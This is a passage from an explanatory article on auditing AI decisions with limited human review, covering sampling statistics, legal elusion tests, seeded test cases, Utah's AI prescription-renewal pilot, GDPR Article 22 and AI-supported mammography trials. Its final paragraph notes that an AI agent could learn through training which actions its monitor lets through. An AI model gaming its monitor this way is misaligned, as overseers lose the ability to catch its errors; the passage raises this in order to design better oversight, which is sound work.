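6. Look for the cause of each error, search the other cleared claims for the same cause, and fix the checker. After a major change, start the count again, because the old sample describes the old checker.

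The fourth step limits what the audit can find. Auditors who catch only half of the errors in the cases they review would report a rate of about 0.1% instead of 0.21%. If they look only at the file, they will never count an error that leaves no trace in it.

### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of the cleared cases is wrong, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3 / n. Reviewers who find no errors in n random cases can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

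| Reviews without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Working days at 24 reviews a day | Working days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12% | 1 | Less than 1 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 11 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 42 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 125 | 30 |

Small tests therefore prove little about rare errors. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) counts "silent errors", wrong decisions that take effect without any signal for human review. On 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals, two standard agent designs made five or six silent errors each, and Seck's own design made none. That is promising, but with only 11 cases, the design's true rate of silent errors could still be as high as 24%.

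At its actual error rate, the benefits agency should expect about six errors in a sample of 3,000, and the chance of finding none is about one in 500. Finding six would put the number of missed errors between 7 and 41 a day, and the checker's miss rate between about 8% and 34%. So 300 hours of expert time would show whether the checker roughly works, but not whether its catch rate is 75% or 85%.

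### What the audit costs

After reviewing the flagged claims, the experts have time for 24 more reviews a day. If they use all of these on cleared claims, they will come across one error about every 20 days. If they reviewed 100 cleared claims a day, they would come across one about every five days, but they would have to leave 76 flagged claims unreviewed each day.

Auditing cleared claims is a very inefficient way to catch individual errors, because a flagged claim is 80 times as likely to be wrong as a cleared one. If the experts skipped some flagged claims at random to audit cleared ones, they would catch about 11.5 fewer errors a day among the flagged claims and only 0.14 more among the cleared ones.

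The audit can still be worthwhile if it reveals a common cause of the missed errors. Over 30 days at 100 reviews a day, the agency would give up about 345 catches and find about six errors, three of them probably from self-employed applicants. If the agency then fixed the checker, experts would catch nine more errors every day, which would make up for the loss after about 38 working days. If the missed errors had nothing in common, the agency would learn only how many there were, though that may be reason enough to audit if the number could be 220.

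The agency can get more from the same 100 reviews by sampling some kinds of claim more heavily. Suppose 1,000 of the cleared claims fall under a new rule and contain 12 of the 20 errors, while the other 8,524 contain the remaining 8.

| Daily reviews: new rule / other claims | Errors found in 100 days | Simple random reviews needed for an equally precise estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample (about 10 / 90) | 21 | 100 |
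| 30 / 70 | 43 | 139 |
| 60 / 40 | 76 | 100 |
| 90 / 10 | 109 | 27 |

To estimate the total, the agency must weight each error by the number of claims it represents. In the 60 / 40 split, each review under the new rule represents about 17 claims, and each review elsewhere represents 213. This split finds more than three times as many errors as a simple random sample, with no loss of precision. The 90 / 10 split finds even more but provides little information about most of the claims, where there could be an unexpected problem.

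The same approach works for harm. If a wrong decision about a large payment does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, reviewers should sample large payments more heavily, even if errors among them are no more common.

### How lawyers test what software set aside

Lawyers have been arguing about this kind of audit for more than a decade. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the case. The lawyers set aside the documents that software ranks low or labels irrelevant. In an elusion test, they check a random sample of these to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share that are relevant after all. This rate corresponds to the 0.21% of cleared claims that are wrong.

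In 2012, a Virginia court in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* let the defendants use such software over the other side's objections. The software marked about 173,000 of 1.3 million documents as relevant, and sampling indicated that about 80% of those were. About 2.9% of the sampled documents it had set aside were also relevant. Across all 1.1 million set-aside documents, that would come to about 33,000, or 19% of all the relevant ones. This miss rate was close to that of the benefits agency's checker, although the elusion rate was 14 times as high.

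An elusion rate means little without the base rate. If the benefits checker flagged 476 claims at random, 99% of the cleared decisions would still be right. The agency has to compare the errors the checker missed with the errors it caught, as the lawyers did.

A 2018 order in a price-fixing case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out a more thorough test. A subject expert reviews up to 3,000 documents: 500 that human reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded. The expert doesn't know which group a document came from, and so can't defer to the reviewers or the software. The test measures how many relevant documents were missed by the reviewers and by the software. Under the order, finding roughly 70% to 80% of the relevant documents is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove that the review was adequate.

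Lawyers disagree about how much of this testing to require. Schieneman and Gricks argued in 2013 that the duty of reasonable inquiry calls for statistical checks when lawyers use such software. Grossman and Cormack replied in 2014 that requiring particular tests could raise costs without improving the search. The side being asked for documents also usually judges its own sample, and it has an interest in finding few relevant documents. A benefits agency that audits its own checker has a similar interest, which is a good reason to have someone outside the project review part of the sample.

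### Test cases with known errors

With seeded test cases, an organisation puts known errors in the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch, so it doesn't have to wait for real errors to turn up, as it does with an audit.

Airports have done this for years with software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener is supposed to raise the alarm. Whether or not they do, a message then reveals that the threat was a test. The software records each screener's catch rate.

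These pictures test only how well screeners read X-ray images. In 2015, news organisations reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators' tests covered the whole checkpoint, including the scanners and hand searches.

A benefits agency has the same choice. It can place wrong decisions among the flagged claims to measure the experts' catch rate, or send them in before the checker to measure how many errors the checker and experts catch together. In the running example, 100 test cases sent in before the checker would lead to 72 corrections.

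An audit of cleared claims can't detect the 8 errors a day that experts approve, because those claims were flagged. Seeded cases can test whether experts catch such errors, and measuring a catch rate this way takes much less work. If experts catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, their true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. But seeded cases don't show how many real errors there are, and they cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include.

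Test cases can mislead if they are easier to catch than real errors. Suppose the review process as a whole catches 90% of the test cases but only 72% of real errors. An agency that makes 72 corrections a day would infer that there were 80 errors and that 8 got through, when there were actually 100 and 28 got through.

The current proposal for AI agents is in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026. It recommends adding invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses to the actions that await human approval. If the right answers to old cases are uncertain, reviewers should first work them out with plenty of time and resources. The organisation can compare those answers with reviewers' decisions under their normal workload to see how many errors they miss because they are rushed.

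The same paper recommends tracking the catch rate on these cases alongside figures such as approvals per hour and how often reviewers overrule the AI. It also proposes asking reviewers to reconstruct a completed task by explaining what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. A reviewer who rejects an obviously bad command might still fail that test. The paper recommends these controls but gives no catch rates for them.

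Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. An airport's library of threat pictures is limited, so screeners can see the same gun more than once, or notice one that doesn't fit naturally in the bag. Invented benefit claims may lack old letters, or use the same few addresses. Reviewers who notice such signs will catch nearly every test case without getting any better at finding real errors. The agency can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on old errors, changing the personal details and retiring each case after a few uses. It also needs a reliable way to withdraw the test claims before it pays them.

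### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing how far it can reduce human review once an AI system has a good record. In January 2026, the state allowed the company Doctronic to use an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. The patient answers questions about the medicine and their health, and the AI either recommends renewal or passes the request to a physician.

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

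1. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Other accounts define the first 250 differently. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes them as the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also applies the number to each group of medicines. The difference matters because 250 patients in total would mean an average of between one and two per medicine, and some medicines might have none.

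Under either version, 250 reviews without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%, or 12 wrong renewals in every 1,000. If the next 1,000 reviews also found no errors, the limit would fall to 0.24%, but physicians would do those reviews after the prescriptions had gone to the pharmacy.

A related Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, has explicit pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. An AI system with four disagreements would pass the first test, but its true disagreement rate could be as high as about 3.6%.

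Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician disagreed, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two agreed with the AI.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so this step could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second look at a sample of the approved renewals would have shown whether the first physicians had missed anything. Utah state officials offer a fairer comparison in their slides, where they report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

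Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the renewals were safe, because the physicians judged them from the information the AI had gathered. Some of the medicines require blood tests, but Jaiswal and colleagues, in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results. They write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The American College of Physicians also argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI is safe to use independently.

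The state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension in April. Officials refused, saying that physicians were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). Physicians were still doing so in July, though Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In October, Utah approved three more health AI pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026).

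Later figures are less reassuring. Nonalgorithmic cites data that journalists obtained on 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals reviewed by physicians, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, that is more than 2%, well above the rate consistent with a clean sample of 250. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

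Another weakness of the planned third phase is that it sets the review sample as a percentage of renewals instead of a fixed number. At fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, a 5% to 10% sample would be at most seven reviews, and collecting another 250 would take more than three years. At a million renewals a month, the same rule would require at least 50,000 reviews, far more than the service needs to estimate the error rate. A fixed minimum number of reviews, with extra samples for medicines that need blood tests, would work better at both volumes.

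The count should also restart when the system changes. Physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it didn't renew, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more. Approving more may well be right for patients, but the earlier reviews can't show how safe the additional approvals would be.

### Is a cleared case a solely automated decision?

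Sampling also leaves open whether the decisions that no one reviews are lawful. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, all of which require safeguards, cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises such decisions.

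If the AI refuses a claim, the checker clears the refusal and no person looks at it, the natural reading is that Article 22 applies, because the checker is also an AI. Expert reviews and audits of other claims don't help this claimant, though the agency could cite them in its defence. Binns and Veale point out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) that a process with adequate human input overall can still make solely automated decisions about some people.

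The guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 support this reading. Human oversight takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful, not a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An auditor who checks a random sample of cleared claims a week later does none of this for the claims outside the sample.

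Flagged claims are not automatically safe either. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered SCHUFA, a German company that calculated credit scores and sold them to banks. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, people would have had little protection at the stage that largely settled the outcome.

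That case involved two separate companies, so it's less certain how the ruling applies to a checker and an expert at the same agency. But if experts approve almost everything the AI proposes, a court could reasonably treat the AI's output as the decision. Seeded test cases would give the agency some evidence that its experts use their own judgement.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. It permits more of these decisions than EU law does, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, and many disability claims would fall under those limits.

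An agency could avoid much of the problem by letting the AI grant claims in full but sending every refusal to an expert. But if the agency refused a fifth of its claims, the experts would receive 2,000 refusals a day and could review only 500.

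## Breast cancer screening as a test of the whole arrangement

The benefits agency has to spend expert hours to learn what its checker missed. A breast cancer screening programme gets much of this information without spending those hours, because many cancers that nobody saw on a mammogram grow until they cause symptoms. A cancer diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is called an interval cancer. Cancer registries record these cases whether or not anyone suspected a mistake.

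In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, so an arrangement with AI has to match two experts. Screening also covers enough women to measure rare errors, which matters because radiologists find cancer in only about five of every 1,000.

In screening, the AI affects how much human reading each mammogram gets, but radiologists still decide which women to recall for further tests. At the agency, by contrast, the AI decides the claims and people check some of them. At least one person read every mammogram in the three studies below, so none of the studies directly tested what happens to cases that nobody sees.

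### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how reading worked in the AI group:

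1. A commercial AI system, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the image.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the image unaided and then turned on marks that showed where the AI had found something suspicious.
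4. For the riskiest 1% of images, their instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. As in standard screening, they could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
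| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The 44% fall in readings follows mostly from where the threshold was set. Only 7.2% of the images scored 10, so most of the others needed one reading instead of two. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, say that the choice of threshold determines the reduction in every triage study they reviewed. The trial was needed to find out how the reduction would affect the number of missed cancers.

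*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier safety analysis of the trial, shows how strongly the cancers were concentrated among women with high scores. The table covers the first 40,000 women in the AI group. The last column assumes, as the researchers do, that a radiologist reads 50 images an hour, and it leaves out consensus meetings and further tests.

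| AI score | Images | Readers per image | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | About 33 minutes |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | About 4 hours |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 100 hours |

A second reading of the low-scoring images would have found very little. The images that scored 10 contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found in this group. That figure overstates the share of cancers the AI catches, because it excludes those the radiologists missed. In earlier retrospective studies of the same software, only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10.

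### What "non-inferior" means

MASAI mainly tested whether fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88.

No trial can show that two methods are exactly equal, so researchers in a non-inferiority trial decide beforehand how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable, then check whether the results rule out anything worse. The MASAI team set its margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the reading time saved. This would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Whether the time saved would justify that increase is a value judgement.

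The AI-supported method narrowly passed. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The results don't show that AI reduced interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes a radiologist who calls the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately calls it nonsignificant. The difference was 11 cases, which chance alone would often produce.

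Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of missed cancers. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Many of the others were presumably too faint to see or had not started growing. If a quarter of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group were clearly visible misses, there were about 23 such misses. The margin allowed a 20% rise in all interval cancers, or about 19 more. If all 19 were clearly visible misses, such misses would have risen by about 80%.

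Such an increase is unlikely, because radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers at screening, a difference too large to put down to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of the known cancers in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the standard group (262 of 355). The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

It is less clear how much these extra detections help women. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, which leaves 65 more overall. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so unless the difference is due to chance, the standard group must have had about 65 more undetected cancers. Some of these will be found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm.

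The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on whether the extra cancers detected with AI were harmless. AI screening did not increase detection of the lowest grade of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the other. Results from the next screening round should help settle the question.

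### Triage and assistance at the same time

MASAI can't show how much of its result came from triage, because radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks. Triage probably lost a few cancers by removing second readers, since Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The gain must then have come mainly from the scores and marks. An organisation that copied the triage but hid the AI's findings should expect to save time, but not to catch 29% more errors.

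The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the AI's risk scores, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. This approach tries to use the same tendencies that cause automation bias and the low-prevalence effect. The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whose images the AI put in the top 1%, so they weren't simply obeying it.

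Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is now running the AI on the standard group's images. The team can then compare how radiologists read images of similar risk with and without AI. This should show how the AI changed the radiologists' decisions, though it won't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks.

The standard group's double reading was also not blind, since the second radiologist in this region normally sees the first one's assessment. Programmes in which the two radiologists read independently may lose more by dropping one of the readings.

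### Tags and alerts in Germany

Germany's PRAIM study kept both readers and tested whether AI could direct their attention. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on 463,094 women at 12 sites. The AI system, made by the company Vara, did two things:

- It tagged the least suspicious images, 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases.
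- It kept a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist read these images without help first. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

The safety net alerts a radiologist only after they have made an independent judgement, and only if that judgement differs from the AI's. In the AI-supported group, it covered 3,959 images. Radiologists saw alerts for 2,233 of these and accepted 1,077, just under half. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

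Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on images tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on images without a tag or alert. They still recalled 1,905 women whose images were tagged normal, and 20 of these women had cancer.

The tag may have made readers less likely to find cancer. With AI support, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 images tagged normal (20 in 154,891). The AI also rated the images in the control group, where neither reader submitted a report through the AI software, and readers found 0.23 per 1,000 among those it rated normal (25 in 107,164). But these counts are small, and a radiologist who noticed something odd in a "normal" image may have switched to the other software to report it. Readers with AI support also recalled slightly more of the women whose images the AI rated normal, so they don't seem to have been careless.

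That kind of switching is the study's main weakness. Radiologists chose for each image whether to use the AI software. Some read the "normal" images with it and then moved to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first lacked a useful zoom function. The control group therefore contained more suspicious images.

Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%. After the researchers adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the images, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6%. More than half of the reported gain depends on this adjustment. The adjustment passed the researchers' checks, including one with a placebo in place of the AI, but Ciurescu and colleagues are right to trust MASAI more. In situ cancers accounted for more than half of the adjusted gain, which makes overdiagnosis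 a bigger concern here than in MASAI.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. This is the closest any of the three studies comes to the agency's cleared claims. However, the calculation includes only cancers that radiologists found, so it leaves out any in "normal" images that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The researchers have not yet reported interval cancers.

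### Different workflows for the same women

MASAI tested one way of using AI, while the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared 17 for the same 10,889 women in northeast Scotland. Two people read every mammogram as usual while the AI ran in the background. If the AI recommended a recall and the readers did not, senior readers reviewed the mammogram. The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the AI had replaced some of the second readings.

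| Workflow | Human readings | Recalls | Cancers found (routine reading found 106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, then another look at images only the AI would recall | +6% | +11.3% | 11 more |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | −44% | −5.8% | 1 fewer |
| AI replaces the second reader only if both see no reason to recall | −37% | −12.2% | No change |
| The same, with another look at images only the AI would recall | −31% | −0.8% | 11 more |
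| Three stricter versions of the previous workflow | −33% to −36% | −2.9% to −5.6% | 9 or 10 more |

(The workflows use different AI thresholds, and the savings assume that one person takes the extra look. If three people did so, the 31% saving would shrink to 19%.)

The best workflow saved slightly fewer readings than the one that saved the most. It used the extra readings on images where the AI and the readers disagreed, and these found 11 more cancers, or one for every 122 images given an extra reading. A routine second reading finds one for about every 2,300 images, according to the meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite.

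The first reader in these workflows doesn't see the AI's opinion, which keeps the two judgements separate. But in the simulation, the first readers behaved as they did when they knew a colleague would read the same image. A reader whose only partner is an AI might become more careful or less so. The AI also couldn't process about 10% of the mammograms, and these would still need two readers. GEMINI has no interval cancer results yet, so "no change" means only that the workflow lost none of the cancers that routine reading found.

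An extra review helps only if the reviewers recognise a correct flag. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this with 22 readers and past mammograms from 50,000 women in the UK. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, human arbitrators dismissed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled the AI on some women who later turned out to have cancer.

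### How much of a radiologist's time this saves

A 44% cut in readings may reduce the need for radiologists by much less, because screen-reading can be a small part of their work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated the effect for Norway, where 16 breast centres screened about 247,000 women in 2024. Reading every mammogram twice took 6.5 person-years, even at a generous minute per reading. The centres had 70.7 full-time radiologist positions, so screen-reading was only 9% of the work. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of that, or 4.5% of radiologists' time.

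The rest of the job includes consensus meetings, tests on recalled women, and care for patients who come in with symptoms. A recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, the same as 60 readings. On these figures, the whole saving would disappear if the share of women recalled rose from 3.2% to about 4.8%.

In MASAI, recalls rose much less than that. At the Norwegian rates, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 807 hours, and 83 extra recalls would take up 83 of those hours. The trial didn't measure reading time, but the real saving was probably smaller because AI triage removes second readings of the easiest images, which are also the quickest to read.

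Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers. Any organisation that wants to save expert time with triage should first do the same calculation and find out how much of that time goes into the step that triage shortens. If the benefits experts spent most of their day on appeals and interviews, even a perfect checker would save little of their time.

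### What carries over to other AI decisions

MASAI supports cutting two expert readings to one when an AI rates the risk as low. The agency has a harder problem because its experts can review only 5% of claims, and no human reads the rest. Hospitals that already have two people check each prescription or scan are in a much better position to copy the trial.

Screening programmes also know roughly how many cancers to expect. The MASAI team planned its safety analysis around this, and could have stopped the trial if the detection rate had fallen from the usual five per 1,000 women to three. The agency doesn't know its base rate, so it would need an audit sample to interpret a similar fall.

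Ground truth that arrives later is the hardest condition to reproduce. MASAI's comparison used 175 interval cancers, which the researchers could count without re-examining 106,000 women. In the running example, 28 of every 10,000 decisions are wrong and still take effect, so the agency would need about 62,500 decisions to collect 175 such errors. Most of these errors would go unreported, so experts would have to review every decision again. At six minutes each, that would take 6,250 hours, or all of the experts' time for 125 working days.

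Some other fields get this information without having to look for it. A lender eventually learns which of its approved borrowers default, and a software company learns about many of its bugs when something breaks. But the information can arrive late, and the AI may have changed by then. MASAI's main result came out more than three years after the last woman joined, and it applies to version 1.7.0 of Transpara. During PRAIM, which lasted less than two years, Vara updated its AI models three times.

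Even mammograms, which seem like a stable kind of input, change enough to cause problems for screening AI. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a UK programme in which the vendor's recommended threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local calibration cut the rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment then roughly tripled it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers also had to reset the threshold of Google's mammography AI when 12 UK sites ran it alongside routine screening.

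The remedy Ciurescu and colleagues suggest is to monitor the distribution of the AI's scores, because a sudden shift shows up within weeks, long before anyone knows which decisions were wrong. This would suit other organisations too. Benefit claims probably change more than X-ray images do, since rules, forms and applicants' circumstances all change.

The Swedish radiologists were also unusually experienced. Most read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The AI group's advantage in cancers found grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial, which suggests the radiologists improved with practice, though chance could explain the change. A 20-month trial can't show whether radiologists will still read as well after ten years of working with AI. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead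 people to rely on the AI too much.

MASAI is the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to have reported results so far, and it tested one AI system in one region. Trials in Norway, with 150,000 women, and the United States, with 400,000, have yet to report. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening without waiting for those results, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

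Further trials in screening won't show how triage performs against an adversary, because tumours can't adapt their appearance to get a low score. A dishonest applicant can learn what kind of claim the checker clears, and training could teach an AI agent which actions its monitor lets through. Errors would then move into the low-scoring cases, and a finding such as six cancers in 30,464 images would no longer be a safe guide to how many errors those cases contain.
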